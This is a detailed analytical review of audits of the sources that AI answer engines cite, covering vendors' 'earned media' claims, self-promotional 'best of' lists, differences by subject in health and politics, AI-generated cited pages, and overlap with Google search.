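The best-known figures come from Muck Rack, which sells software that public-relations (PR) teams use to find journalists and track coverage. One of its products shows clients which outlets appear in chatbots' answers about them, so the company gains if clients believe that press coverage shapes those answers. Its chief partnerships officer, Edelsburg, told a PR audience in *Proving PR's Power*, "You Can't Pay to Influence LLMs".

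Muck Rack has published three editions of its study. For the first, in July 2025, it questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and sorted over a million links into nine categories, listed in beSpacific's *What is AI Reading*. The December edition, Muck Rack's *What is AI Reading?* (2025), again covered over a million links and added Perplexity. The May 2026 edition returned to three chatbots and covered more than 25 million links in 17 industries. According to Muck Rack's *Generative Pulse* (2026), 84% of those links went to earned media, 27% to journalism and 0.3% to paid content.

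Most of the 84% is therefore not press coverage. It includes government sites, academic research, encyclopedias and "third-party corporate content". MediaPost's *The AI Media Arena* gives the largest categories in May: journalism at 27%, corporate blogs and content at 24%, encyclopedias and aggregators at 17.4%, owned media at 13.7% and government at 8.6%. (Żatuchin's 17.6% for brand-associated sites is in the same region as the owned share.)

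One company's blog post about another counts as earned media. The December edition labels the category "Third Party Corporate/Blog (Earned)" and defines it as corporate content that doesn't belong to a company or product "targeted in the query". One of its sample questions asks for the pros and cons of Babbel compared with language apps like Pimsleur. If a chatbot answered with a link to a blog post by a third app's company, arguing that its own lessons are better than both, the link would count as earned media.

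About a third of the sample questions name no company, and the rule works even more strangely for them. One is about where to buy soccer balls for indoor and outdoor use. Read literally, the definition gives this question no target, so a sports shop's own page would count as third-party content. The July definition of paid media included "sales landing pages", which might have covered the shop's page, but only 0.3% of links were labelled as paid in May, so it can't have covered many such pages.

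Corporate blogs and company-owned pages together account for about 38% of the links in May 2026, well ahead of journalism. The three editions also look less stable once the corporate content is separated. The fourth row of the table is the second row minus the third.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Over 1 million | Over 1 million | Over 25 million |
| Earned | 89% | 82% | 84% |
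| Other companies' blogs and content | 37% | 24% | 24% |
| Earned without that content | 52% | 58% | 60% |
| Journalism | 27% | 25% | 27% |
| Unpaid | 95% | 94% | 99% |

Muck Rack presents the earned share as consistent, but other companies' content fell 13 points between July and December, which Muck Rack attributes to the models citing management consultancies less. Links to sources outside the corporate world rose over the same period, although the headline figure fell. If everything unpaid is either earned or owned, the share of brands' own pages also doubled, from about 6% to 12%. Small changes mean little, because the December figures are marked "subject to slight tweaks" and the chatbots weren't quite the same each time.

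The figures in the unpaid row probably reflect a change in labels. The December edition seems to count press releases as paid, since it puts them at about 6% of links and unpaid media at 94%. In May, press releases were a separate category with 1.1% of links, according to PR Daily's *Updated data gives new peek into what’s fueling AI search today*.

The mix of cited sources also depends on the type of question. Journalism probably supplies 46% of the links for questions about industry trends, 23% for "best of" questions, 19% for how-to questions and 18% for comparisons. MediaPost, which published these figures, presents them as the share of questions of each kind, but its percentages for all six kinds add up to 155%. Reading them as journalism's share of links would also fit Muck Rack's statement that questions about industry trends draw more than twice as much journalism as how-to questions.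 If this reading is right, people choosing a product see about half as much journalism as people following an industry.

The 84% figure has critics within PR. Clare, in *The 84% myth*, argues that clients take "earned media" to mean press coverage and will spend money on media relations that can't deliver the results they expect from the figure. Clare directs a PR agency that tracks brands in AI answers, so he has a competing product, but the objection follows from Muck Rack's own categories.

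In their reply, *What does 'earned' mean in the age of AI?*, Muck Rack executives Dzugan and Zebian concede that "earned" is "probably not a perfect label" and deny that media relations drives 84% of AI visibility. They also defend counting Wikipedia as earned because a link to it often leads back to reporting. Of 58,490 references on the Wikipedia pages of 489 large American companies, 60% were to journalism. This is a fair point about Wikipedia, but it doesn't justify counting corporate blogs as earned. They also claim that brands neither own nor pay for more than 80% of the cited sources. This is true only of the brand in the question, because other companies own the pages that account for 24 of those percentage points.

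In *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, Kumar (2026) analysed over 100,000 answers from five engines about more than 100 brands and found that about 78% of citations went to corporate websites. Kumar works for another vendor, Ranqo, which tracks brands in AI answers and drafts articles meant to attract citations. Most of the 78% went to companies other than the brand Ranqo was tracking, so Muck Rack's rule would count much of it as earned media. Ranqo's questions are mostly about what to buy ("shoes for flat feet"), which probably explains part of the gap between 78% and 38%.

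### Brand, earned and social sources compared with Google

In August 2025, a University of Toronto group sent 1,000 ranking requests, such as "Rank the best smartphones from 1 to 10", to ChatGPT's search model and, as a baseline, to Google (Chen and Chen, 2025, *Generative Engine Optimization*). There were 100 requests for each of ten product categories, in versions for the United States and Canada. A language model labelled each site as brand (manufacturers, retailers and other companies that provide products or services), earned (independent media, reviews and comparison sites) or social (forums and user-made content, including YouTube). This definition of earned is stricter than Muck Rack's, which includes Reddit and shops.

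The Canadian results for three product groups were as follows.

| Products | System | Brand | Earned | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Google | 36.6% | 40.6% | 22.8% |
| | ChatGPT | 30.9% | 69.1% | 0% |
| Consumer electronics | Google | 22.8% | 54.1% | 23.1% |
| | ChatGPT | 22.1% | 77.6% | 0.3% |
| Software | Google | 53.8% | 31.8% | 14.4% |
| | ChatGPT | 25.8% | 74.2% | 0% |

ChatGPT's earned share was higher still in the United States for cars (81.9%) and electronics (92.1%), and about the same for software (72.7%). Chen and Chen describe this as an "overwhelming bias" towards earned media. But in the Canadian electronics results, Google and ChatGPT had nearly the same brand share, and ChatGPT cited reviews in place of forums. Software was the only category in which ChatGPT cited far fewer company sites than Google.

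The answer engines also differ in the kinds of sources they link to. For questions about well-known brands, earned sources made up 93.5% of ChatGPT's links, 87.3% of Claude's, 67.4% of Perplexity's and 63.4% of Gemini's. Brands' sites made up 25.1% of Gemini's links and less than 9% for each of the others, while social sites made up 23.8% of Perplexity's.

Asking for a ranking is almost asking for a review article, so the questions partly explain the high earned shares. A follow-up, *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used 300 questions about consumer electronics: 100 requests for information ("How do OLED TVs work?"), 100 about choosing a product and 100 about buying one. The paper's text doesn't give every share, so figures marked "about" are 100% minus the other two shares.

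| System | Brand | Earned | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 26% | 41% | 34% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | About 34% | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | About 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 39% | 50% | About 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 46% | About 8% |

With this broader set of questions, all four answer engines cited brands' sites and earned media more often than Google did, and forums and social sites less often. The engines were therefore more commercial than Google on these questions, although the 2025 headline suggested they would be less so. Earned sources made up 59–86% of the engines' links when people were choosing a product, and brands made up 52–68% when people wanted to buy one.

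All the models in both studies are now old. Chen and Chen also warn that other categories would have produced different percentages. They thank ktau.ai, "the leader in Generative Engine Optimization", in their acknowledgements, and they end the paper by recommending that brands buy continuous services of that kind. "Earned" also includes comparison sites, which often earn commissions.

### Lists that put their own publisher first

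The payroll example from earlier is a common type of page that marketers call a self-promotional listicle. This is a "best of" article in which a company recommends its own product, usually in first place. Companies write these lists for questions like "best help desk software", and few published them before answer engines arrived.

Chatbots often cite "best of" lists. In *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, Allsopp (2025) sorted the links in ChatGPT's answers to 750 requests to recommend software, products or marketing agencies. Blog posts with "best" lists made up 43.8% of the cited pages. In 34% of the software answers, ChatGPT cited a list published by a company it was recommending. The figure was 17.2% for agencies and only 4% for products, since few manufacturers publish lists that include their competitors. Allsopp works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing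 tools and publishes a few such lists itself.

Ordinary search has the same problem. Allsopp checked 250 Google results pages for "best software" searches and found that 169 of them (67.6%) included a list that ranked its own publisher first. Answer engines that draw on search results will keep encountering such lists.

Measurements from 2026 look much lower at first. *Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026) used Peec AI data to track 232,000 citations for software questions on six platforms from December 2025 to February 2026. About 11% went to lists that recommended their own publisher. The rate was 3.6% for ChatGPT, 10.3% for Google's AI Mode and 10.4% for Perplexity. Wells describes the overall figure as one in ten citations in AI search, but the sample appears to contain only citations to lists, so the 11% would be a share of list citations. The method also flags any list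 that recommends its publisher, even if the publisher is ranked seventh.

Allsopp's 34% and Wells's 3.6% for ChatGPT are closer than they look, because Allsopp counted answers and Wells counted links. Allsopp's 750 answers had 26,283 source links, or about 35 each, of which about 15 went to lists. If a third of the answers each linked to one self-promoting list, those lists would account for roughly 2% of the links to lists. If lists get 43.8% of all links on such questions and 11% of those links go to lists that promote their publisher, self-promoting lists get about 5% of all links, or less than 2% at ChatGPT's 3.6% rate. These are rough estimates that combine different samples. With Kumar's lower figure for lists, about 21% of all citations, the shares of all links would be about half as large.

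ChatGPT may be citing lists less often. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, tracked over 2 million citations and found that ChatGPT's citations to lists of all kinds fell by 30% from December 2025 to January 2026. Wells found no lasting fall in the self-promoting share. These findings can both be true if ChatGPT reduced its citations to self-promoting lists and other lists at similar rates.

A citation to one of these pages doesn't mean that the answer follows its advice. For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win in AI Search*, Ray checked Google's AI Overviews for 100 "best software" searches on three dates between April and June 2026. The Overviews cited 323 self-promoting lists, and in 224 cases (69%) they didn't recommend the company that published the list. For help desk software, an Overview cited a list in which the company Pylon ranks itself first,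 but recommended three of the rivals on that list: Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout.

Ray, a search consultant, believes that Google changed how it treats these lists. The data can't establish that, because all three dates fall after the supposed change. The recommended companies were also much better known, so a model may name them regardless of what the cited pages contain. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that engines name brands their models learned in training as well as brands they find by searching. In 99 of the 323 cases, however, the publisher was still recommended, and the reader saw its own article cited as support.

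Companies can also pay someone else to publish the list. *GEOHunter* (2026) examined a Chinese network that sells placements to ordinary businesses. A typical article ranks several brands of liver-support tablets, with the paying client at the top. On the network's main accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video and social site, such lists grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants began to search the web. These figures don't measure how often assistants cited the lists. But if one were cited, an auditor would probably label it social or earned media. Muck Rack's 0.3% for paid content can include only pages that look paid, so it is weak support for the slogan that nobody can buy influence over a chatbot.

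### When the seller is the best source

For many questions, a commercial page is what the reader needs. A manufacturer sets a product's price, dimensions and warranty terms, so its own page is the primary source, while a newspaper article repeats those facts secondhand and may get them wrong. Muck Rack's December edition gives the example of the warranty on Keurig's coffee machines, for which chatbots mostly use the brand's own pages. In Allsopp's data, 87.2% of the answers about products cited the product page of something they recommended. The high brand shares for purchase questions in the Toronto follow-up are reasonable for the same reason.

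The defence covers what a seller decides or knows best, but not whether the product is worth its price, whether a rival's is better, or whether the buyer needs one at all. A single question can involve both. Muck Rack's examples of simple fact-finding include a request to compare Klipsch's wireless soundbars with those from Sonos "in terms of features and value". The two companies' pages can settle the features, but neither company is a good judge of the value.

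Commercial purpose is therefore a problem mainly when someone asks for a judgment and the publisher gains from one answer. Requests for the best product are the obvious case, but health questions are more serious because the reader may not notice that they involve a choice. Someone who asks how to deal with anxiety hasn't asked what to buy, but a company that sells therapy has a reason to recommend it over waiting or seeing a family doctor. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental-health questions, commercial health sites received 22.6% of the English citations in consumer products, the same share as government and public bodies. Through the programming interfaces, the commercial sites' share was 12.2%. These figures are based on labels for whole sites, so they don't show how many of the cited pages steered readers towards a purchase.

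### How little is known about purpose

Seo and colleagues come closest to measuring what cited pages are for. Of the 761,495 citations they analysed, 21.1% went to company sites and 29.2% to blogs and social media, compared with 17.5% to official institutions and 8.8% to research. The researchers then checked whether each page's purpose suited the question, using a score from 1 to 5 for each combination of five kinds of question and six purposes. A promotional page cited for a factual question would score low. Ten information science specialists independently rated the same combinations. Only 5.1% of citations received one of the two lowest scores, which the researchers attributed to the large number of pages meant to inform.

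Company pages were four times as common as clashes of purpose. Most of those pages may have helped, which is plausible for Stack Exchange questions about programming or bicycle repair, where a manufacturer's manual may be the best source. Or the classifier may have missed well-disguised marketing. Either way, the 5.1% is probably too low for shopping questions, because few of the questions in the data were about what to buy.

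Other researchers infer a page's purpose from the type of site. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how well models find information, treats news, scientific, government, encyclopedic and archival sites as "informational" and all others, including company, blog and charity sites, as "non-informational". This is a workable way to decide which sites to score for credibility, but it would label a drug's official leaflet on its maker's site non-informational and a newspaper's sponsored article informational.

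There is even less evidence on the stated purpose of cited sites. Muck Rack sorts pages by who owns them, the Toronto group by three types of site, and Seo and colleagues by how the text reads. None of them recorded the purpose stated on the cited sites' "About" pages, so their results can't show what share of citations goes to sites that present themselves as informative, or how many of those sites also sell something.

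## How the mix changes with the subject of the question

An answer engine may cite mainly shops for questions about running shoes but mainly government sites for questions about vaccines. Averages over many subjects hide these differences, so some auditors choose a subject first and then classify the sources. The best evidence comes from audits that test the same engines on several subjects and label sites consistently. Comparing one team's health audit with another's politics audit is riskier, because the two teams may have labeled the same site differently.

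### Four public topics in 2023

Li and Sinnamon (2024), in *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, audited chatbots' sources in June 2023, when chatbots with web search were only a few months old. They picked 48 popular Canadian searches, 12 each on climate change, vaccination, renewable energy and trust in the media, and entered each one daily for seven days into ChatGPT, Bing Chat (now Microsoft Copilot) and Perplexity. ChatGPT gave no sources at the time. The other two gave 3,448 citations to 355 sites, which the researchers sorted by hand into 14 types. The table shows the three largest types.

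| Topic | Engine | Government | Business | News and media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Bing Chat | 25.0% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| | Perplexity | 32.2% | 4.6% | 22.6% |
| Vaccination | Bing Chat | 36.2% | 2.3% | 18.3% |
| | Perplexity | 26.9% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Renewable energy | Bing Chat | 2.4% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| | Perplexity | 7.0% | 43.6% | 10.0% |
| Trust in the media | Bing Chat | 3.3% | 15.4% | 35.3% |
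| | Perplexity | 0.0% | 25.7% | 29.6% |

The mix of sources depended far more on the topic than on the engine. Businesses received at least 40% of each engine's citations on renewable energy but less than 5% on climate change. Li and Sinnamon conclude that the sources have a commercial bias. Both engines seemed to handle the energy questions as commercial queries, though the researchers hadn't meant them that way.

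Some of the questions did invite commercial sources, though. One was whether renewable energy stocks would go up. Another was about "alternative energy solutions", and Perplexity's answers often mentioned a company called Alternative Energy Solutions. With only 12 questions on the topic, a few like these can shift the result a lot. Repeating the questions every day for a week doesn't fix this, because the wording stays the same. The audit also had no baseline, so it can't show whether the energy citations were skewed towards businesses.

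The low commercial shares on the other topics depend partly on the labels. The researchers put WebMD, Healthline and Verywell Health under "digital media", a group that received 20.6% of Bing Chat's citations on vaccination. An auditor who counted for-profit publishers as businesses could raise Bing Chat's commercial share on vaccination from 2.3% to as much as 22.9%. (Its share on energy could rise too, to at most 61%.)

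Li and Sinnamon also report a geographic bias toward American sites, which received 65% of the citations although the questions came from Canada. The mental-health audit *Sources of Truth* found something similar three years later. When asked questions in Spanish, the engines most often cited Spanish-language pages on US government sites, which may not suit a reader in Bogotá or Madrid. However, all the testers were in the United States, which may have affected which sites the engines cited.

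### Politics, health and the environment

*Synthetic Sources?*, a larger audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, used 712 questions from real users. The 257 questions on health and 175 on politics came from people trying out search-connected chatbots in spring 2025. That collection had no suitable questions about the environment, so the researchers took the other 280 from a chatbot that answers from United Nations reports on climate and biodiversity. People who use such a chatbot probably ask more scientific questions than most, so the three sets differ in more than subject.

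The researchers entered every question on the websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 sites. About 12% of the health answers had no citations, compared with 8% of the answers on the environment and 6% of those on politics.

The engines cited 59.1% of the sites only once and another 16.5% twice. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations. Government sites received 33.0% of the citations to these 25, which the researchers describe as a "relatively strong reliance on official sources".

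As with Reddit's share of the top ten, this figure covers only the most-cited sites. These government sites received

$$0.330 \times 23.8\% \approx 7.9\%$$

of all citations. The true government share is probably higher, because the other 76.2% of citations must include more government sites. As the researchers sorted only the top 25 by type, their figures allow anything from 7.9% to 84.1%.

Even the 7.9% depends on a debatable label. It counts PubMed and PubMed Central, two related databases run by a US government library, as government sites, but *Sources of Truth* labels them academic. If they moved to the research group, the government sites in the top 25 would fall to 4.2% of all citations, and the research sites would rise from 4.0% to 7.7%, overtaking them.

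The top 25 list also depends on which questions were asked. It includes the US Environmental Protection Agency, climate.gov and the UN's climate panel, and nearly half of all the cited pages came from the environment questions. The study doesn't break down source types by subject, so it can't show whether chatbots cite more government sites for political questions than for health questions.

### Pages that AI wrote

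The main aim of *Synthetic Sources?* was to find out how many of the cited pages were AI-generated. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for pages cited by Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The next table, calculated from the study's counts, shows the share of each engine's cited pages that were AI-generated, by subject. The totals include pages whose text the researchers couldn't extract, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

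| Engine | Politics | Health | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.7% | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Perplexity | 5.1% | 12.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini | 8.6% | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 22.2% | 31.6% | 25.8% |

In the study's figures, AI-generated pages made up 16.3% of the pages cited for health, 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. Politics had the lowest rate for all four engines, and health had the highest for all but ChatGPT. The paper names the environment as the subject with the most AI-generated sources. It does have the most by number, but its answers also cited far more pages overall.

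The reliability of these rates depends on the detector, Pangram, which made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts that the researchers generated with recent models. But the human texts all dated from before 2022, so this test doesn't show how Pangram classifies pages that a person wrote and then polished with AI. In a harder test, Pangram missed 31.4% of 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-generated material. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages that chatbots cited, the overall rate would be about 23% instead of 16%. This assumes that AI wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers couldn't confirm.

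A different detector found a higher share of AI-written pages among ChatGPT's health sources. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, put 100 health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and checked the cited pages with Originality.ai. The tool could classify only about half the pages and flagged 22.6% of those as AI-written, or about 11% of all cited pages, compared with 6.4% in the table. The questions and ChatGPT versions also differed, so the choice of detector may not explain the whole difference.

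The AI-generated pages in *Synthetic Sources?* were spread across many sites, with the top 35 supplying only a quarter of the total. Some of these sites appear to consist almost entirely of AI-generated pages. Pangram flagged all 62 cited pages from iere.org and all 41 from biologyinsights.com. On politics, the AI-generated pages that Copilot cited came most often from factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so one AI system was relying on text from another. But Pangram also flagged 61 Reddit pages, 35 of 78 pages from the *Times of India* and 11 from the US government's earth.gov. Counting sources by type would not identify these pages as AI-generated. A page isn't wrong just because AI wrote it, and knowing that AI wrote it doesn't reveal its purpose.

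### Law, health sciences and library science

The mix also differs between academic subjects. In *Better than a Google Search?* (abstract in ArnoldIT's *AI, Students, Studies, and Pizza*, 2025), Friesen and Roy asked ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions based on the skills that professionals need in law, health sciences, and library and information science. For the citations, they recorded the type of source, the organisation behind it, the publication date and whether it was free to read.

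The chatbots cited more scholarly sources for health sciences questions and were more likely to cite blogs and professional websites for law questions. The abstract gives no percentages, so the size of the difference is unclear. The chatbots rarely cited paywalled sources. They also rarely cited court decisions or systematic reviews, which are central to legal and medical research.

One plausible explanation is that different kinds of sources are free to read in medicine and law. PubMed Central offers a huge number of medical papers for free. Much of the specialist legal literature is in subscription databases, but law firms publish free explanations of the law, partly to attract clients. An engine that can't get past paywalls could therefore cite law firms without favoring them. The comparison between disciplines doesn't test this explanation.

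### Commercial and public sources on health

More audits cover health than any other subject, and several of them separate commercial sites from government and research sites. The next table compares four. *Sources of Truth*, in the first row, put 20 questions about mental health to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Jacques and colleagues, in the second, took their questions from common health searches. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, in the third, covers only 48 sources. The fourth row is *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, in which Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) asked Copilot in Japanese whether 30 popular dietary supplements work against six conditions.

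| Questions and system | Commercial | Government | Research | Hospitals and clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, three engines, 2026 | 22.6% | 22.6% | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Common health searches, ChatGPT, 2026 | 12.4% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 30.6% |
| Lupus drugs, ChatGPT-4o | 18.8% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 2.1% |
| Supplements, Copilot in Japanese, 2023 | 10.4% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 4.0% |

The commercial column is much less comparable than it looks because the studies define the category differently. *Sources of Truth* counts private practices as commercial, while Jacques and colleagues put the websites of professionals and private practices in a separate category, with 11.9% of the sources. Adding that category to their commercial one gives 24.3%, close to the 22.6% for mental health. When their coders couldn't tell the two kinds of site apart, they also used a score of how prominent the site is on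 the web. They labeled sites scoring 45 or less as practices and those scoring higher as commercial, so a site's prominence could decide its label regardless of what its owner sold.

The supplements figure of 10.4% could be far too low, because it covers only manufacturers, shops and Amazon. Another 61.4% of the links went to what Liu and colleagues call unregulated medical knowledge websites, such as blogs and personal articles. They believe that many of these sites have a commercial purpose but didn't count how many, so the commercial share could be anywhere from 10.4% to 71.8%. Their broader grouping also oddly counts manufacturers' sites as "verified" sources, alongside government and hospitals. Without the manufacturers, verified sources fall from 27.3% of the links to 19.5%. Official information was available, since the researchers used evaluations from Japan's National Institute of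 Health and Nutrition to help judge the answers.

*Sources of Truth* has better evidence for its labels. Two people independently checked 200 of the less-cited sites, and the automatic labels agreed with each person's about as well as the two people agreed with each other (κ of 0.86 and 0.89, against 0.88). ChatGPT cited government sites most (26.4%), while Perplexity cited research most (24.3%) and AI Overviews cited commercial sites most (25.7%).

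The mix of sources varies much more with the kind of question than with the engine. Research sites received 56.9% of the citations for questions about whether a treatment works, and nonprofit and advocacy groups received 41.6% for questions about where to find help in a crisis. Commercial sites had their largest share, 33.7%, for questions about medication, with many links to drugs.com and GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts.

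The medication questions also raise the overall commercial share. They were only three of the 20 questions but supplied over a third of the English citations, because ChatGPT gave its longest lists of links in answers about medication and treatment guidelines. For the remaining questions, the commercial share is about 16%. The average user who asks one question about mental health may therefore see a smaller share of commercial sites than the overall 22.6%.

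Telling the engine to list its sources changed no source type's share by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the commercial share rose slightly. Readers may also find it hard to sort the sources themselves if they look for signs of medical review. In the audit by Jacques and colleagues, 71.1% of the commercial pages carried a statement that a medical professional had reviewed them, compared with 13.4% of the government pages.

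*Trust, truth and transparency* (Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy, 2026) compared nine chatbots on six questions about surgery. Questions about cancer drew more journal articles and more pages from charities and professional societies. The question about weight-loss surgery drew more health portals, such as WebMD, perhaps because the web has more commercial material on that subject. The version of the chatbot also mattered a great deal. Journal articles made up 47.3% of the references from ChatGPT-5's "Think" mode, while health portals, news sites and blogs made up 54% of those from the standard ChatGPT-5.

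Marketing sites circulate another set of health figures, in which about 31% of chatbots' citations go to health media, 23% to commercial sites and 23% to academic research. eMarketer's *AI chatbots answer health queries using a mix of health media* attributes them to Outcomes Rocket, which analysed 5,472 citations in August 2025. The last two percentages are close to those in *Sources of Truth* but don't confirm them, because the categories differ. According to MR Branding's *AI’s Sources of Truth* (2025), "health media" includes both the Mayo Clinic, a nonprofit hospital group, and WebMD, a for-profit publisher. *Sources of Truth* counts WebMD as commercial, so the figures could be much further apart if both used the same categories. MR Branding also repeats the figures without the questions that produced them, which makes them of little use for comparing subjects.

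### Which differences recur

The most consistent difference is among health questions. Engines cite more commercial or unregulated sites when a question concerns something companies market to consumers, and more research or charities when it concerns the evidence on a serious illness. Medication questions fit this pattern in *Sources of Truth*, as does weight-loss surgery in the audit by Sidhu and colleagues. In the supplements audit, unregulated sites received about 69% of the links on obesity and 70% on constipation, but 54.5% on cancer. Liu and colleagues point out that companies in Japan seem not to advertise supplements as cancer treatments. The three audits used different engines, languages and labels, so one team's method is unlikely to explain the pattern.

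Chatbots also tend to cite research when asked specialist medical questions, as with the lupus drugs. *AI dialogues in cartilage repair* found that ChatGPT's 20 sources on growing cartilage tissue were almost all governmental or academic. The field is still mostly laboratory science, so clinics and companies probably publish less about it for patients.

News outlets received 18.3% of Bing Chat's citations on vaccination in 2023, but far less in the other health audits that count them separately: 0.7% for mental health, 0.8% for common health searches and 3.2% for supplements. The vaccination audit included questions that are as much political as medical, such as why vaccine mandates are unethical. The share of news probably depends more on whether a subject is publicly disputed than on whether it is medical.

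Other findings give less clear evidence that chatbots rely heavily on business sites for energy questions. An infoDOCKET summary of Muck Rack's industry findings lists government sites as the most likely sources for answers about energy. *Synthetic Sources?* includes the International Energy Agency but no energy company in its top 25, although its environment questions were mostly about climate and the natural world. Questions about energy stocks, household suppliers and national policy may differ too much to produce a typical mix of sources.

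These audits also don't show how much engines rely on government sites for health questions in general. The share ranges from 1.5% for supplements to 22.6% for mental health, but the first figure is for a Japanese-language chatbot in 2023 and the second is for three English-language products in 2026. Part of the gap may come from the subject, since governments publish more about depression than about supplements such as royal jelly. Someone would have to put both sets of questions to the same system to separate the effect of subject from the effects of language, date and engine.

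## Side-by-side comparisons with ordinary web search

In a paired comparison, researchers put each question to an answer engine and a conventional search engine at about the same time, then compare the two lists of links, using the search results as the baseline. Because the questions are the same, differences in subject can't explain differences in sources.

### Measuring overlap

The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items in both lists by the number of different items in either. Suppose Google's first page lists ten pages about lawn weeds, an answer engine cites six, and three pages are in both lists. Then

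$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{3}{10 + 6 - 3} \approx 0.23.$$

A low score can exaggerate how much the two lists differ. In this example, half of the engine's six links also appear on Google's page. Even if all six did, the score would be 0.6, because Google lists ten pages.

The medical audit *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) shows how much the measured overlap between AI Overviews and Google's top five results depends on the denominator. Across all the audit's questions, the two had 6,412 sources in common. These made up 44% of the search results, 27% of the Overviews' sources, and 20% of the sources that appeared in either (a Jaccard similarity of 0.20).

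One remedy is the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared items by the length of the shorter list (3/6, or 0.5, for the lawn). *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) used it to compare the sites that chatbots cited on their websites and in their apps. For Doubao and DeepSeek, Jaccard similarity was 0.55 and 0.51 even after the researchers equalised the list lengths. The overlap coefficients were 0.73 to 0.79, so most sites on the shorter list also appeared on the longer one.

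Unequal list lengths don't explain all low scores. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) calculated that if four engines drew lists of their actual lengths at random from all the pages any of them had cited for a prompt, the average Jaccard similarity would be 0.127. The actual average was 0.007, though the test covered only ten prompts.

Jaccard similarity also counts a site once, however often an engine cites it. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found a similarity of only 0.032 between all the sites cited in Baidu's and Google's Chinese-language AI answers, but the two could still rely heavily on some of the same large sites. Rank-biased overlap accounts for ranking, which Jaccard similarity ignores. It compares two ranked lists and gives more weight to agreement near the top.

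### Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed paired comparison. On 7 and 8 December 2025, the researchers sent 11,500 queries to Google Search and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and recorded the AI Overview if Google showed one. The queries included a sample of 5,000 real searches. The rest included shopping searches, debate questions, requests for services near a named city, and complex questions from Reddit.

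The source comparisons use the 7,439 queries for which all three systems returned sources. These aren't a random sample of the original queries, because Google decides when to show an Overview. An Overview appeared for 94.6% of the Reddit questions but only 17.4% of the keyword shopping searches.

The average Jaccard similarity between the lists of individual pages was 0.18 for Overviews and ordinary search, 0.16 for Gemini and ordinary search, and 0.11 for Overviews and Gemini. Each list had about nine links, so an Overview and the search results typically shared two or three pages. The low overlap between Overviews and Gemini is surprising, since Google makes both and builds the Overviews with a Gemini model. Overlap was lowest for shopping keywords, at 0.06 to 0.08, and highest for Overviews and search on debate questions, at 0.24.

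The researchers ran 100 queries twice to see how much of the difference was due to chance. The similarity between the two runs was 0.78 for Google Search, 0.66 for Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. These figures are all far higher than the similarity between systems, so chance can't explain most of the difference.

The researchers also compared Google with Bing on the same 100 queries and found an average rank-biased overlap of 0.14, compared with 0.23 for Google Search and Overviews and 0.21 for Google Search and Gemini in the main data. By this measure, switching from Google to Bing changes the sources more than switching to an AI Overview does, so a large difference from Google is not unique to AI.

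The next table shows how the three systems' sources differ. The top 1,000 sites are the first 1,000 in Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity.

| | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of sources | 8.75 | 9.24 | 9.68 |
| Share of all sources on top-1,000 sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| Queries whose first source is on a top-1,000 site | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
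| Political queries: share of sources with questionable credibility | 10.6% | 11.4% | 15.0% |

Gemini used popular sites less often than search did throughout its lists of sources. Overviews used them almost as often as search but were much less likely to list one first. This 12.7-point gap in first place may matter less to readers than it would between two search engines, because people click the first search result far more than later ones. An Overview shows three sources at once and may draw on all of its sources for its text.

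### Which kinds of site lose out

Grossman and colleagues used a regression to find out which characteristics make a site more or less likely to appear in the AI systems than in search. Their data contained every pair of a query and a source that at least one system returned. In outline, the model is

$$y_{qse} = \alpha_q + \beta g_e + \gamma^{\top} x_s + \delta^{\top}(g_e x_s) + \varepsilon_{qse}.$$

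Here $y_{qse}$ is 1 if system $e$ returned source $s$ for query $q$, and 0 if it didn't. The variable $g_e$ is 1 for the AI system and 0 for ordinary search. The site's characteristics, $x_s$, include its popularity, its category and whether it blocks Google's AI crawler.

$\alpha_q$ is the query fixed effect, which gives each query its own starting level. It absorbs whatever is the same for all of a query's sources, such as the subject or the number of competing pages, so the estimates come from comparing sources for the same query. The important coefficients are those in $\delta$. If the coefficient for government sites were −0.05, the effect of switching from search to the AI system on a site's chance of appearing would be five percentage points lower for a government site than for an otherwise similar site.

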